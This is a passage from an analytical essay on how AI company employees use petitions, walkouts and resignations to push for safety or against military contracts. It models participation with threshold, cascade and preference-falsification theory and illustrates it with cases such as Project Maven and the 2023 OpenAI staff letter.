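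Federal action was slower. In November, Amodei (2026) was still proposing principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including a legal speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this limit internally, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had disagreed with Amodei all year about China and open-source AI.

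The statement accounts for only some of this. The breach at Hugging Face and the speed of progress gave executives and legislators independent reasons to act, and many of the executives had signed because they already held these views. The statement probably helped make "pacing" the common word for the idea, and it directly prompted at least one set of proposals. It may also have made it easier for rivals to discuss limits openly, but no one can observe what they would have done without it.

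An employee can still roughly estimate what one signature was worth. Suppose the whole campaign raised the chance of a useful pacing system by one percentage point. Divided evenly among the 1,324 signers, that is about 1 in 132,000 each. An average signature would be worth about $60 to the employee in the earlier example, who valued a small reduction in catastrophic risk at $8 million. A late signature from someone unknown might be worth a tenth of that, or $6, because the list already contained many similar names. That could justify a few minutes' effort if signing carried no risk, but not if it endangered a promotion.

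### Project Maven and Google's later military contracts

Google employees have petitioned against military work more than once, with very different results. In 2018, about 4,000 of the company's roughly 85,000 employees signed the letter against Project Maven, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google told employees it would not renew the contract, and a few days later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. In October it withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles.

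The policy did not last. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Google as one of four companies to share cloud work worth up to $9 billion. Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, and that July it won a Pentagon AI contract worth up to $200 million. In February 2026, Axios quoted the warning in We Will Not Be Divided that the Pentagon wanted Google and OpenAI to accept what Anthropic had refused. Google reached its agreement on classified work two months later and did not withdraw, despite a letter against it signed by more than 600 employees.

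The difference in numbers is one possible explanation. Nearly 5 per cent of the company signed in 2018, and well under 1 per cent in 2026. Managers may also have learned less from the 2026 signatures. In 2018 they had little experience of staff revolts over military work and could not be sure how many people would leave. By 2026 they had seen eight years of protests and knew that some employees would object to almost any military contract. The 600 names may even have reassured them if they had expected thousands.

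Other things had changed too. Maven was a small contract, reportedly worth about $9 million to Google at first, so giving it up was cheap. By 2026 military work was worth far more, competitors were ready to take it, and Google had already fired staff who protested against Project Nimbus. With so many differences, the two cases can't show how much the number of signatures mattered.

They do give some idea of how long a victory can last. The pledge that followed the Maven petition lasted less than seven years. An employee who signs a similar petition today should base B on a policy that might last that long, not on a permanent one.

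## Walkouts and resignations that need enough people

About a dozen people resigned over Project Maven, far too few to stop Google from doing the work without them. If their departures affected the decision, it was probably because managers feared that more would follow. A stoppage or mass resignation can also work more directly, by leaving a company with too few people to carry on, but only if the number of participants reaches the success threshold, w.

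### The participation game

Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal analysed this problem in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* (1984). In their game, each of n people decides whether to join without knowing what the others will do. Anyone who joins loses c, whatever the outcome. If at least w people join, everyone receives B, including those who stayed out. If fewer join, nobody receives anything. Suppose that B is larger than c, w is at least two, and joining brings no private reward.

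An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which nobody would do better by changing only their own choice. One equilibrium is that nobody joins, because a lone participant would incur c and achieve nothing. Another is that exactly w people join. Any of them who dropped out would avoid c but lose B, and anyone else who joined would incur c without gaining anything, because they would get B anyway.

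No other fixed number of participants is stable. If some people join but fewer than the required number, w, each of them makes a sacrifice that achieves nothing. If more than w join, any one of them could leave without affecting the result.

For exactly w people to join, everyone has to know who is joining. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 people from 100, and everyone would rather be one of the 50 who don't join. Palfrey and Rosenthal therefore also looked for equilibria in which each person joins with some probability q. This probability can describe how unsure colleagues are about each other's choices, so nobody has to choose at random.

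Someone who stays out receives B if at least w of the others join. Someone who joins receives B if at least w − 1 of the others join, but pays c. The two choices differ only when exactly w − 1 others join, so people are indifferent between them when:

P(exactly w − 1 others join) = c/B

This is the participation condition with d set to zero and the inequality turned into an equation. Written out in terms of q, it becomes:

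C(n − 1, w − 1) × q^(w − 1) × (1 − q)^(n − w) = c/B

### An example with 100 researchers

Suppose that 50 of a company's 100 researchers must stop work to win a safety policy. Each values the policy at $200,000, and joining has an expected cost of $8,000, as in the earlier walkout example. Then c/B is 4 per cent, and two values of q make the chance that exactly 49 of the other 99 join equal to 4 per cent:

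| Chance that each researcher joins | Expected number joining | Chance that at least 50 join |
|---|---|---|
| 43.6% | 44 | 12% |
| 55.4% | 55 | 88% |

The same people with the same values could therefore end up with a walkout that usually fails or usually succeeds. The lower figure is a tipping point. If researchers expect each other to join with 40 per cent probability, the chance of being pivotal is only 1.3 per cent. Joining is then worth about $2,500, less than it costs, so people drop out until nobody is left. If they expect 50 per cent, the chance is 8 per cent and joining is worth about $16,000. More people then join, until q reaches about 55 per cent and joining is no longer worth the cost for one more person.

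The chance of being pivotal can't exceed 8 per cent in this example. If the researchers valued the policy at $50,000, c/B would be 16 per cent, and no value of q would satisfy the equation. Either nobody would join, or exactly 50 named people would have to agree to join. A pledge that binds only if enough others sign could help, because nobody would pay for a failed attempt.

The researchers are also unlikely to know the threshold w. If they think w is equally likely to be any number from 30 to 70, and are sure that turnout will fall in that range, one more participant has a 1 in 41 chance of tipping the result. That makes joining worth about $4,900, which is not enough to justify it. So uncertainty about the threshold can prevent a walkout that would have benefited everyone, although it gives people some reason to join when they would otherwise have thought the threshold out of reach.

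### What sets the threshold at an AI company

A walkout or mass resignation needs fewer people if they have a scarce skill that the company depends on. In the example, the company can keep going with 51 researchers but not with 50, so 50 of the 100 have to leave to stop it. If only ten of the 100 can run its training cluster, and it needs at least six of them, then five of those ten could stop it by leaving.

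The effect of a walkout also depends on which team stops work. A strike by maintenance engineers could interrupt service within hours, but if the people training the next model walk out, that model is delayed while the company keeps selling the current one. A strike by safety researchers could backfire, because managers might release a model with less testing.

The company can relieve the pressure by hiring replacements. If exactly 50 researchers resign, it can resume work after hiring one person. If 60 resign, it needs to hire 11, which takes nearly six weeks at two hires a week. Very specialised researchers would take longer to find, and a company may struggle to recruit them if the resignations have damaged its reputation.

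AI now does much of the work that strikers would withhold. By September Claude was writing over 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions, according to a securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Anthropic also estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of its code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

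These figures don't show whether w is rising or falling. Suppose AI tools let each researcher in the example do twice as much. The company then needs only 26 people to keep going, so w rises from 50 to 75. If it then lays off half its researchers, it has 50 left and still needs 26, so w falls to 25. Each remaining person directs more of the work and is harder to do without. Researchers lose the most leverage while AI can cover for absent staff but the company has not yet cut its numbers. They would lose all of it if AI could do the work unsupervised.

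### Is staff leverage shrinking?

Some employees think it already has. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports comments from Laura Nolan, who left Google over Project Maven. She said that companies want to move money into AI and believe it may replace engineers. She also said that after Maven, Google closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Those closures make it harder for employees to find others who would join a stoppage, though they don't change how many people it needs. A DeepMind researcher said that some colleagues did not know about the spring 2026 letter against the Pentagon deal.

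Curi writes that top researchers still constrain executives. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an auditing bill in California. An OpenAI investor said that chief executives have to embrace regulation to keep their best scientists, and a source close to the US administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company.

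The researchers may be getting too much credit. Curi's sources also say that executives were adapting to a political backlash and to safety incidents, and that companies wanted to shape rules they now saw as inevitable. A cancelled donation is a much smaller concession than a cancelled military contract. More than 20 directors and vice presidents openly signed the letter against Google's Pentagon deal, according to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, but the company went ahead. The evidence is consistent with most engineers losing leverage while a few researchers can still win small concessions from their employer.

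### The Google walkout of 2018

The largest stoppage at a major AI developer did not come close to halting its work. In October 2018 the *New York Times* reported that Google had paid Andy Rubin, the creator of Android, a $90 million exit package after finding an accusation of sexual misconduct against him credible. Rubin denied the accusation. On 1 November employees around the world walked out at 11.10 a.m. local time. Organisers put the number at more than 20,000, over a fifth of the company's roughly 94,000 staff.

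The Google employees who walked out wanted the company to stop forcing employees to take harassment and discrimination complaints to private arbitration instead of court. They also demanded equal pay and opportunity, a public report on harassment, a safe and anonymous way to report misconduct, a chief diversity officer who answered directly to the chief executive, and an employee representative on the board.

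A week later Google made arbitration optional for individual claims of sexual harassment and assault, and promised more openness about its investigations. In February 2019 it made arbitration optional for all disputes with employees. It did not put an employee on the board or change whom the diversity officer reported to.

Two of the organisers, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, said in April 2019 that Google had retaliated against them, which the company denied. Both had left by the end of July. Some of the networks employees built in this period continued after they left, and in January 2021 a few hundred workers launched the Alphabet Workers Union.

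The walkout therefore worked more like a very large petition than like the game above. Search and email kept running, and managers responded to the publicity and to the number of angry employees. Joining also required little sacrifice, since it took an hour or two and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had told staff they would have support if they wanted to take part. The walkout is weak evidence that thousands would join a stoppage long enough to delay a model, or that Google would give up a major contract if they did.

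### Exit and voice

Someone who objects to what an employer is doing can also resign on their own. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called this exit and contrasted it with voice, which means staying and trying to change the organisation. Loyalty makes people more willing to stay and argue. The possibility of exit also strengthens voice, because managers tend to listen more to people who could leave.

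Actual departures can weaken the pressure for change inside a company. Hirschman began with Nigeria's railways, which stayed inefficient even though customers could send their goods by lorry. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, had switched. An AI company whose most worried researchers leave may likewise find it easier to carry on as before.

But people who stay to object can lose influence. Hirschman discussed officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who opposed the Vietnam War but kept their jobs. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, whose objections were predictable and easy to discount. The dissenters could tell themselves that things would be worse without them, so they always had a reason not to resign.

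Hirschman also pointed out that nobody can fully leave a public good or a public harm. Someone who stops buying a bad toothpaste is rid of it, but a researcher who leaves an AI company still lives with whatever it builds. The choice is then between voice from inside the company and voice from outside. Two resignations in autumn 2026 were attempts at voice from outside.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

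Coxon, a researcher who worked on pretraining, the main stage of building a language model, announced his resignation on 8 September. He was leaving the industry after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he considered the companies' safety work inadequate under competitive pressure but did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

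He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he expected the pressure to race would lead to cut corners. He left after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, which made his warning harder to dismiss as an attempt to raise the company's value.

Coxon urged other researchers to consider using the moment to call for different conditions. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that two senior colleagues responded publicly without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees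 tend to be more concerned.

Their replies show how resigning and speaking out reinforced each other. Coxon's resignation drew the attention, and people with direct knowledge of Anthropic's safety research then confirmed the main point. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) counted 169 million views for Coxon's resignation within five days, 28 times as many as for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

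Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and he called for a slowdown the same month. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI stopped building AI models. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

A columnist for Fortune (2026) objected that Coxon's warning was too vague to act on because it named no project that regulators could shut down. This is fair criticism of the posts as policy advice. Their vagueness may also explain why senior people could agree with them so easily, because Coxon had not asked Anthropic for anything specific that it could refuse.

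### Sofia Liguori leaves DeepMind

Liguori raised her concerns inside Google for more than a year before leaving. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that she returned from maternity leave in August 2025 to a team looking for beneficial uses of AI, where she worked on making electricity grids more efficient. She wrote to her immediate colleagues about Project Nimbus, the cloud contract with Israel. A senior manager turned down her request to discuss it in a team meeting. When she shared news articles containing the word "genocide" in internal channels, they were deleted for breaching the rules on aggressive language.

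She also signed the letter to Pichai against the Pentagon deal, but the deal went ahead. She told Breese that she still saw value in fighting from the inside but had become too disgusted with the company to stay. She resigned on 20 October and spoke to the press, despite a contract clause that barred her for life from disparaging Google.

Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, had also resigned earlier that month. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was too weak for military work or for building superintelligence safely. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reproduces much of the BBC's report, including Google's reply that it reviews such contracts consistently and protects employees who raise concerns.

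In early November, a Google executive told British staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who criticise the company after leaving. Breese credits Liguori with helping to bring this about, though researchers still at DeepMind were challenging the clause at the same time. The military contracts did not change, but the resignation may have made it easier for the next person who leaves to speak out.

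### Should worried employees quit?

A forum post titled *Do you work at an AI lab?* urged employees to resign at once, arguing that the technology will end in disaster and that they are free to stop building it. One reader disagreed, despite putting the chance that AI kills everyone above 50 per cent. The reader argued that a replacement would probably be almost as good at making AI more capable and care far less about the danger, so it would be better to stay until many employees could press for a pause together.

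A current DeepMind employee similarly told the BBC that people at the start of their careers could fill the jobs of those who leave, in "a changing of the guard".

In a made-up example, 1,000 researchers contribute equally to a company's progress. One leaves, the post stays empty for three months, and the replacement is 95 per cent as productive. Over the first year, this sets the company back by about two and a half hours. Had the researcher stayed, they might have had a 1 in 200 chance of persuading managers to delay a risky release by 30 days, an expected delay of 3.6 hours. If the chance were 1 in 2,000, the expected delay would be about 20 minutes. Staying therefore slows the company more than leaving if the chance is 1 in 200, but not if it is 1 in 2,000, and few employees could tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

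The comparison leaves out what people do after they resign. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast that may have influenced more people than he could have reached from inside. Most people who resign don't get that large an audience. Staying also has a less obvious downside, because safety research can make AI more useful. For instance, training models on human ratings began partly as safety work and helped turn chatbots into popular products.

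Employees also worry that leaving would help a less careful rival. In June, Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would change who leads without creating the wider deliberation it thought necessary (Quartz, 2026). Amodei told CNN that if Anthropic moved too slowly, the wrong people would end up controlling the technology. Coxon rejected this reasoning in an online question session that 凤凰网's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026) describes. He wrote that if the race really is inevitable, you should not take part in it. He also accused Anthropic of largely starting the latest race, towards self-improving AI, because it believed that race was inevitable.

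Whether a mass departure would help depends on how likely it is to lead governments and companies to agree on a slowdown. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if a careful company keeps the lead, 12 per cent if departures hand the lead to a rival, and 4 per cent if they lead to a slowdown agreement instead. The departures then reduce the risk only if the chance of an agreement is above 25 per cent. If the rival is no less careful, any chance is enough. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much the companies differ in how careful they are, and employees of every company may be inclined to think well of their own.

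When a reader objected to quitting, the forum post's author suggested a strike instead, to demand that companies drop capabilities work in favour of alignment. Unlike a pay rise, this demand would, if met, leave many strikers with no job to return to, because they work on capabilities. They would have to ask for something narrower, such as a transfer to safety research or outside testing before a release. One commenter replied that strikers would just get fired for now, but that a strike might achieve something in a year or two. A union could organise one, though a reader warned that it might put salaries ahead of safety.

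Separate resignations can make a later stoppage harder. In the example with 100 researchers, suppose 55 would be willing to stop work over safety. If six of them quit one at a time and the company replaces them with people who aren't worried, only 49 are left, too few for a stoppage that needs 50. If the company can't fill the posts, it has 94 researchers and still needs 51 of them working, so a stoppage needs only 44 people and the remaining 49 are enough.

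## How participation spreads: joining thresholds and cascades

In Palfrey and Rosenthal's game, everyone decides without knowing what the others will do. But employees can often see who has already signed a letter or walked out, and many wait until enough colleagues have joined. A person's joining threshold is the number of others who must be taking part before that person joins. It differs from the success threshold, w, which is the number of participants the action needs to succeed.

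### Granovetter's model

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square. Each has a joining threshold, which is the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. A chain in which each person's joining leads others to join is called a cascade.

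If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, one person still breaks a window, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a demented troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, though the two crowds differ by only one person. Likewise, a letter that gets one signature may come from a workforce almost identical to one in which everyone would sign.

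To find where a cascade stops, let F(r) be the share of people whose thresholds are no higher than r. If a share r has joined at one moment, the share at the next moment is F(r). Participation stops growing when:

F(r) = r

In the original crowd, F(0) is 1 per cent, F(1%) is 2 per cent, F(2%) is 3 per cent, and so on up to 100 per cent. In the altered crowd, F(0) is 1 per cent and F(1%) is also 1 per cent, so the riot stops at one person.

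Such jumps also occur when thresholds follow a bell curve. Granovetter considered 100 people whose thresholds average 25. If the standard deviation is 12, about two-thirds of the thresholds lie between 13 and 37, and only about four people join. At a standard deviation of about 12.2, the number of participants leaps from about six to almost 100. Above that point, there are just enough people with very low thresholds for each group of joiners to bring in the next. A much wider spread lowers participation again, because more people have thresholds too high for them ever to join.

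Macy and Evtushenko point out that Granovetter shifted attention from the average level of interest to its distribution. An organiser who knew only that the average employee would sign once 25 colleagues had could not tell whether to expect four signatures or 100.

The model assumes that people join more readily when others have done so, but some field experiments on expected turnout contradict this. Granovetter allowed for exceptions, such as a cautious person who joins a riot when half the crowd has joined but leaves when the riot grows large enough to provoke reprisals.

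### What an early joiner can add

If the person with a threshold of 10 had stayed at home, the original riot would have stopped at ten people, so that person accounts for 90 of the 100 rioters. If the crowd were instead staff whose strike needed 40 participants to succeed, each of the 40 people with the lowest thresholds would be pivotal, because the strike would fall short if any one of them stayed out. The other 60 would not affect whether the strike succeeded.

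In the altered crowd, any of the 99 onlookers could start a full riot by joining before reaching their threshold. That would make two rioters, enough for the people with a threshold of 2 to join, and everyone else would follow. People in Granovetter's model never join early, because they respond only to the number who have already joined. An employee who thought ahead and knew their colleagues' thresholds might join early to set off the rest.

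For an early joiner, p can be estimated as the chance that the chain would stop without them multiplied by the chance that it would reach w with them. In the earlier walkout example, 40 of 100 engineers are needed. If ten have committed and our employee becomes the eleventh, another 29 must follow. If each person who joins has a 95 per cent chance of being followed by another, the chain reaches 40 with a probability of 0.95²⁹, or about 23 per cent. Somebody else might have become the eleventh anyway, so suppose the chance that the chain would have stopped without our employee is only one in five. Then p is about 4.5 per cent, nine times the 1 in 200 in the original example.

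The answer depends heavily on how likely each person is to find a follower:

| Chance that another colleague is ready each time | Chance of reaching 40 | p | pB, if B is $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.7% | 0.9% | $470 |
| 95% | 23% | 4.5% | $2,260 |
| 99% | 75% | 15% | $7,470 |

Joining the walkout had an expected cost of $8,000 and a private reward of $500, so even a 99 per cent chance of each further person following falls just short of making it worthwhile. A potential 35th participant would need only five more people to follow, which has a 77 per cent chance of happening if each is 95 per cent likely to do so. But with 34 people already committed, somebody else would also be more likely to take the 35th place if that person didn't.

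The calculation is simpler for a petition, which has no success threshold. If each signer brings in an average of m others, one signature leads to 1/(1 − m) signatures in total, as long as m is below 1. An m of 0.5 gives two signatures and an m of 0.9 gives ten. In the earlier petition example, ten signatures would raise the value of signing from $5 to about $50.

Employees cannot look up m or the chance of finding the next follower. Granovetter noted that thresholds are hard to measure before people act and that they change with the situation, so someone's behaviour in one campaign is a poor guide to the next. The outcome also depends on chance. If 100 people are drawn at random from a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 per cent is equally common, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them is willing to start a riot, and a 14 per cent chance that one person starts and nobody follows.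 All 100 join in fewer than 3 per cent of such crowds.

In 1977, David Dozier tried to predict real cascades using data on family planning in 23 Korean villages. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how women's thresholds depended on their circumstances, then forecast how many women in the other five would adopt contraception. The forecasts beat ordinary statistical methods only when those circumstances explained more than half of the variation in thresholds. Granovetter, who describes the study, cautions that some of the information could not have been collected in advance. Staff at an AI company would have even less information to base a forecast on, since they have seen only a few comparable campaigns.

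### Friends and teams

People pay more attention to friends than to strangers. In one of Granovetter's examples, someone with a threshold of 50 per cent is in a crowd of 100 people, 48 of whom have joined. The crowd includes 20 of this person's friends, 15 of whom have joined. If each friend counts double, the share who have joined looks like 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and the person joins.

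In network versions of the model, such as the one in the university lecture slides *Social Contagion* (2013), people respond only to their own contacts and might join when a third of them have. Suppose a company of 1,000 consists of teams of ten. Everyone has 12 close contacts, nine in their own team and three elsewhere, and joins once four of the 12 have joined. If four people in the same team decide to act, the other six will join them, even though four people are less than half a per cent of the company. The action then stops, because people in other teams have only three contacts outside their own team and need four to join. Closing internal mailing lists, as Google did after Project Maven, can remove even those links between teams.

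A close-knit team can also hold out after the other 990 employees have joined, because each member still sees only three participants among their 12 contacts. If one member then joins for their own reasons, the other nine each see a fourth participant and join too. An organiser at this company would do better to find one willing person in each team than to recruit ten people from the same team.

Friendships do not always help a cascade. When Granovetter's colleague added friendships to a simulation of the crowd that had stopped at one rioter, participation rarely rose above five or ten people. In the crowd where all 100 had joined, adding friendships made a single rioter the most common result, because the chain had depended on every person responding to exactly the right number of others.

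### Views that people keep to themselves

Staff may also stay quiet because they don't know how many colleagues agree with them. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) distinguished a person's private preference, which they would express in a secret ballot, from the preference they express in public. People who oppose a powerful government may pretend to support it to avoid punishment, which Kuran called preference falsification, but they suffer for compromising their integrity. The risk of speaking out falls as the opposition grows, so each person has a point at which they would rather speak honestly.

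Suppose everyone at a company privately wants slower AI development. An employee who said so alone would suffer $10,000 of damage to their career, and $100 less for each percentage point of the staff who also spoke up. Employees would pay between $2,000 and $9,500 to avoid the discomfort of hiding their views, with the amounts spread evenly across that range. Even the most uncomfortable employee would speak only after 5 per cent of colleagues had, so nobody speaks.

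The tipping point is reached when staff expect 20 per cent of their colleagues to speak. If they expected 15 per cent, only 13 per cent would be willing to speak, and the campaign would lose support until it failed. If they expected 25 per cent, 27 per cent would be willing, which would encourage more people until everyone had spoken. An anonymous survey showing how widely staff shared the concern might be enough to raise expectations above 20 per cent.

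A small change in how uncomfortable people find silence can have the same effect. If an incident made silence $400 more uncomfortable for every employee, still nobody would speak. If it made silence $600 more uncomfortable, the most uncomfortable employee would speak without waiting for anyone, and everyone else would follow.

Kuran used this reasoning to explain why revolutions surprise even well-informed people. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted it would succeed. In December 1978 his aides were still looking for a country to take him when his French visa expired in April. Once people start speaking openly, they reveal so many old grievances that the revolution looks inevitable in hindsight. In 1991 Kuran applied the same theory to the collapse of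 communist governments in Eastern Europe.

Kuran assumes, as Tullock did, that people ignore their own influence on the outcome. But convictions matter more in his model than in Tullock's, because hiding a strong conviction is more uncomfortable than hiding a weak one. This helps explain why some of the Shah's supporters stayed loyal at great personal risk even after he had lost.

The theory probably applies less to AI companies than to dictatorships. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, notes that Kuran and Lohmann emphasised how little people in authoritarian states know about each other's beliefs. AI researchers can talk to each other at lunch and read each other's posts. Still, almost a quarter of the early signatories of the Pacing the Frontier statement signed anonymously, so some employees were unwilling to support it publicly. The union ballot at DeepMind will be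 a better test, since nobody will have to reveal how they voted.

An explanation based on hidden views can also fit any outcome. If a revolt happens, a supporter of the theory can say that people had been concealing their discontent, and if it doesn't, that they still are. Researchers can only test the theory by measuring private opinions beforehand.

### When everyone copies everyone else

Employees sometimes follow colleagues because they assume those colleagues know something they don't. An informational cascade begins when it makes sense for someone to copy the people before them, whatever their own evidence suggests. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this can lead a whole group to make the same mistake.

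Suppose a petition is worth signing only if a new model is dangerous, and there is a 50 per cent chance that it is. Employees decide one at a time. Each has run a private test that gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time, and can see what earlier colleagues decided but not their test results. Ana goes first and signs if her test looks bad. Once she has signed, Ben signs too if his test looks bad. If his test is reassuring, it cancels out what he inferred from her signature, so he tosses a coin.

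If Ana and Ben have both signed, Chloe should sign even if her own test is reassuring, because their two signatures together outweigh it. Others therefore learn nothing about her test from her signature, so everyone after her is in the same position she was. If Ana and Ben had both declined, nobody after them would sign, however bad their own tests looked.

With tests that are right a share a of the time, the chance that a long line of people ends up copying the right decision is:

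a(a + 1) / [2(1 − a + a²)]

If each employee's test is 60 per cent accurate, the group is right 63 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent accuracy, it is still wrong in one case in seven. If 100 employees with 60 per cent tests had compared results and followed the majority, they would have been right about 98 per cent of the time. An official who knew that any later signatories had copied Ana and Ben should put the chance of danger at 63 per cent, whether the petition had two names or 500.

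Real petitions are more complicated, partly because people see who signed but rarely who read the text and declined. Some signers also explain their reasons, which gives colleagues evidence to weigh for themselves, whereas a name alone may only encourage more copying. The difference matters most when well-known experts sign first, as the chief scientists did on Pacing the Frontier.

Informational cascades are also fragile. If everyone is relying on the same two people, one published test result can be enough to change everyone's mind. Conformity enforced by punishment, by contrast, tends to become more robust as more people conform. Bikhchandani and colleagues see this as the main difference between their explanation and earlier ones. If people signed a petition by copying others, it could quickly lose support after a reassuring report, but it might not if they signed under pressure from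 colleagues.

### OpenAI in November 2023

The fastest and most complete employee revolt at an AI company took place over a single weekend. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. On Sunday it appointed Emmett Shear as chief executive. By Monday morning hundreds of employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought him back.

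Wired initially reported 490 signatures, in a passage that Slashdot's *Nearly 500 OpenAI Employees Threaten To Quit Unless Board Resigns* reproduces. The journalist Kara Swisher posted a count of 505, which Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) quotes, and later leaks of the list had 667 and 702 names. Wired updated its figure to 738 in *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported 747 by the end of the day. Some other reports gave a slightly lower final total.

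| Count | Signatures | Share of about 770 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Wired's first report | 490 | 64% |
| Swisher's post | 505 | 66% |
| Second leak | 667 | 87% |
| Third leak | 702 | 91% |
| 5.10 p.m. Eastern time | 738 | 96% |
| End of Monday | 747 | 97% |

This looks like a cascade, but people can also act together because the same thing has happened to all of them. Granovetter borrowed the sociologist Max Weber's example of people in a street who put up their umbrellas because it has started to rain, not because others are doing so.

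OpenAI's staff had strong personal reasons to sign. The dismissal endangered a share sale, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that valued the company at $86 billion and would have let employees sell some of their shares. Threatening to resign was also much less risky financially than usual. Fortune (2023) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted to leave, and that Marc Benioff of Salesforce offered to match their pay. Several executives signed at the outset, so junior staff had little reason to fear punishment from their own managers.

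The speed of signing isn't enough to determine how much people influenced one another. When people respond separately to the same news, signatures usually come fastest at first and slow down as fewer people remain, whereas a cascade starts slowly and speeds up before slowing down for the same reason. The two patterns look alike near the end, and almost two-thirds of the staff had already signed by the first public count. The shared document also crashed under the load, so some names appeared well after people had decided to sign.

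The evidence of influence is better for the later signers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who did not sign, said there was pressure to sign, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #8*. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had removed Altman, later said that many employees feared retaliation if they didn't support him. Holding out also became more conspicuous as the list grew. About 280 employees hadn't signed when Wired first reported the letter, but by 5.10 p.m. only 32 hadn't. If Altman returned, he could more easily identify the employees who had not asked for him back.

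Many of the employees who did not sign worked on the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. At least 19 of the 68 employees missing from the third leaked list, or 28 per cent, had left by September 2024. Sherwood News cites a Live Data analysis which found that only 41 of the 702 people on the list, or about 6 per cent, had left. Some of the 68 may have been away that weekend, and safety researchers had other reasons to leave in 2024. But the gap suggests that many non-signers disagreed with their colleagues, and the low turnover among signers suggests that most of them wanted to stay at OpenAI under Altman.

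Shared interests therefore probably explain most of the signatures, while influence or pressure probably explains a good part of the last third. Hardly any signer can have been pivotal, since OpenAI could not have carried on as before even with 600 resignations instead of 747. The most likely exception is Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a board member had helped to remove Altman. He signed the letter and publicly apologised, which left three directors holding out.

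Those three did not give in at once, even though 97 per cent of the staff opposed them. Altman returned on 22 November after further negotiations, in which investors and Microsoft also pressed for his reinstatement. Fortune credits the threat of a mass departure with ending the dispute. Sutskever, Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their board seats, while Adam D'Angelo kept his. Altman did not immediately regain his seat, and he agreed to an investigation into his conduct.

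The signers accused the board of having "undermined our mission and company", but they were defending a chief executive against the non-profit board whose job was to oversee him. Staff who threatened to leave over safety would probably face opposition from that chief executive, and they might lower the value of their own shares if they succeeded. A rival would also have less reason to offer them all jobs if they wanted to slow AI development. Only a small fraction of OpenAI's staff signed Pacing the Frontier, although signing it did not involve a threat.

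## Whether people join more or less when they expect others to join

A cascade can grow only if people become more willing to join as others do. Economists call these decisions strategic complements, and call them strategic substitutes if people become less willing to join when they expect more others to take part. Granovetter's rioters treat each other's actions as complements, while Olson's free riders treat them as substitutes because each would rather leave the work to somebody else. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Protests as Strategic Games* that many recent models of protest assume complements, but their own experiment found substitutes.

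### Why theory allows both answers

Expected turnout can change p, d and c in the participation condition, and it can push each of them up or down.

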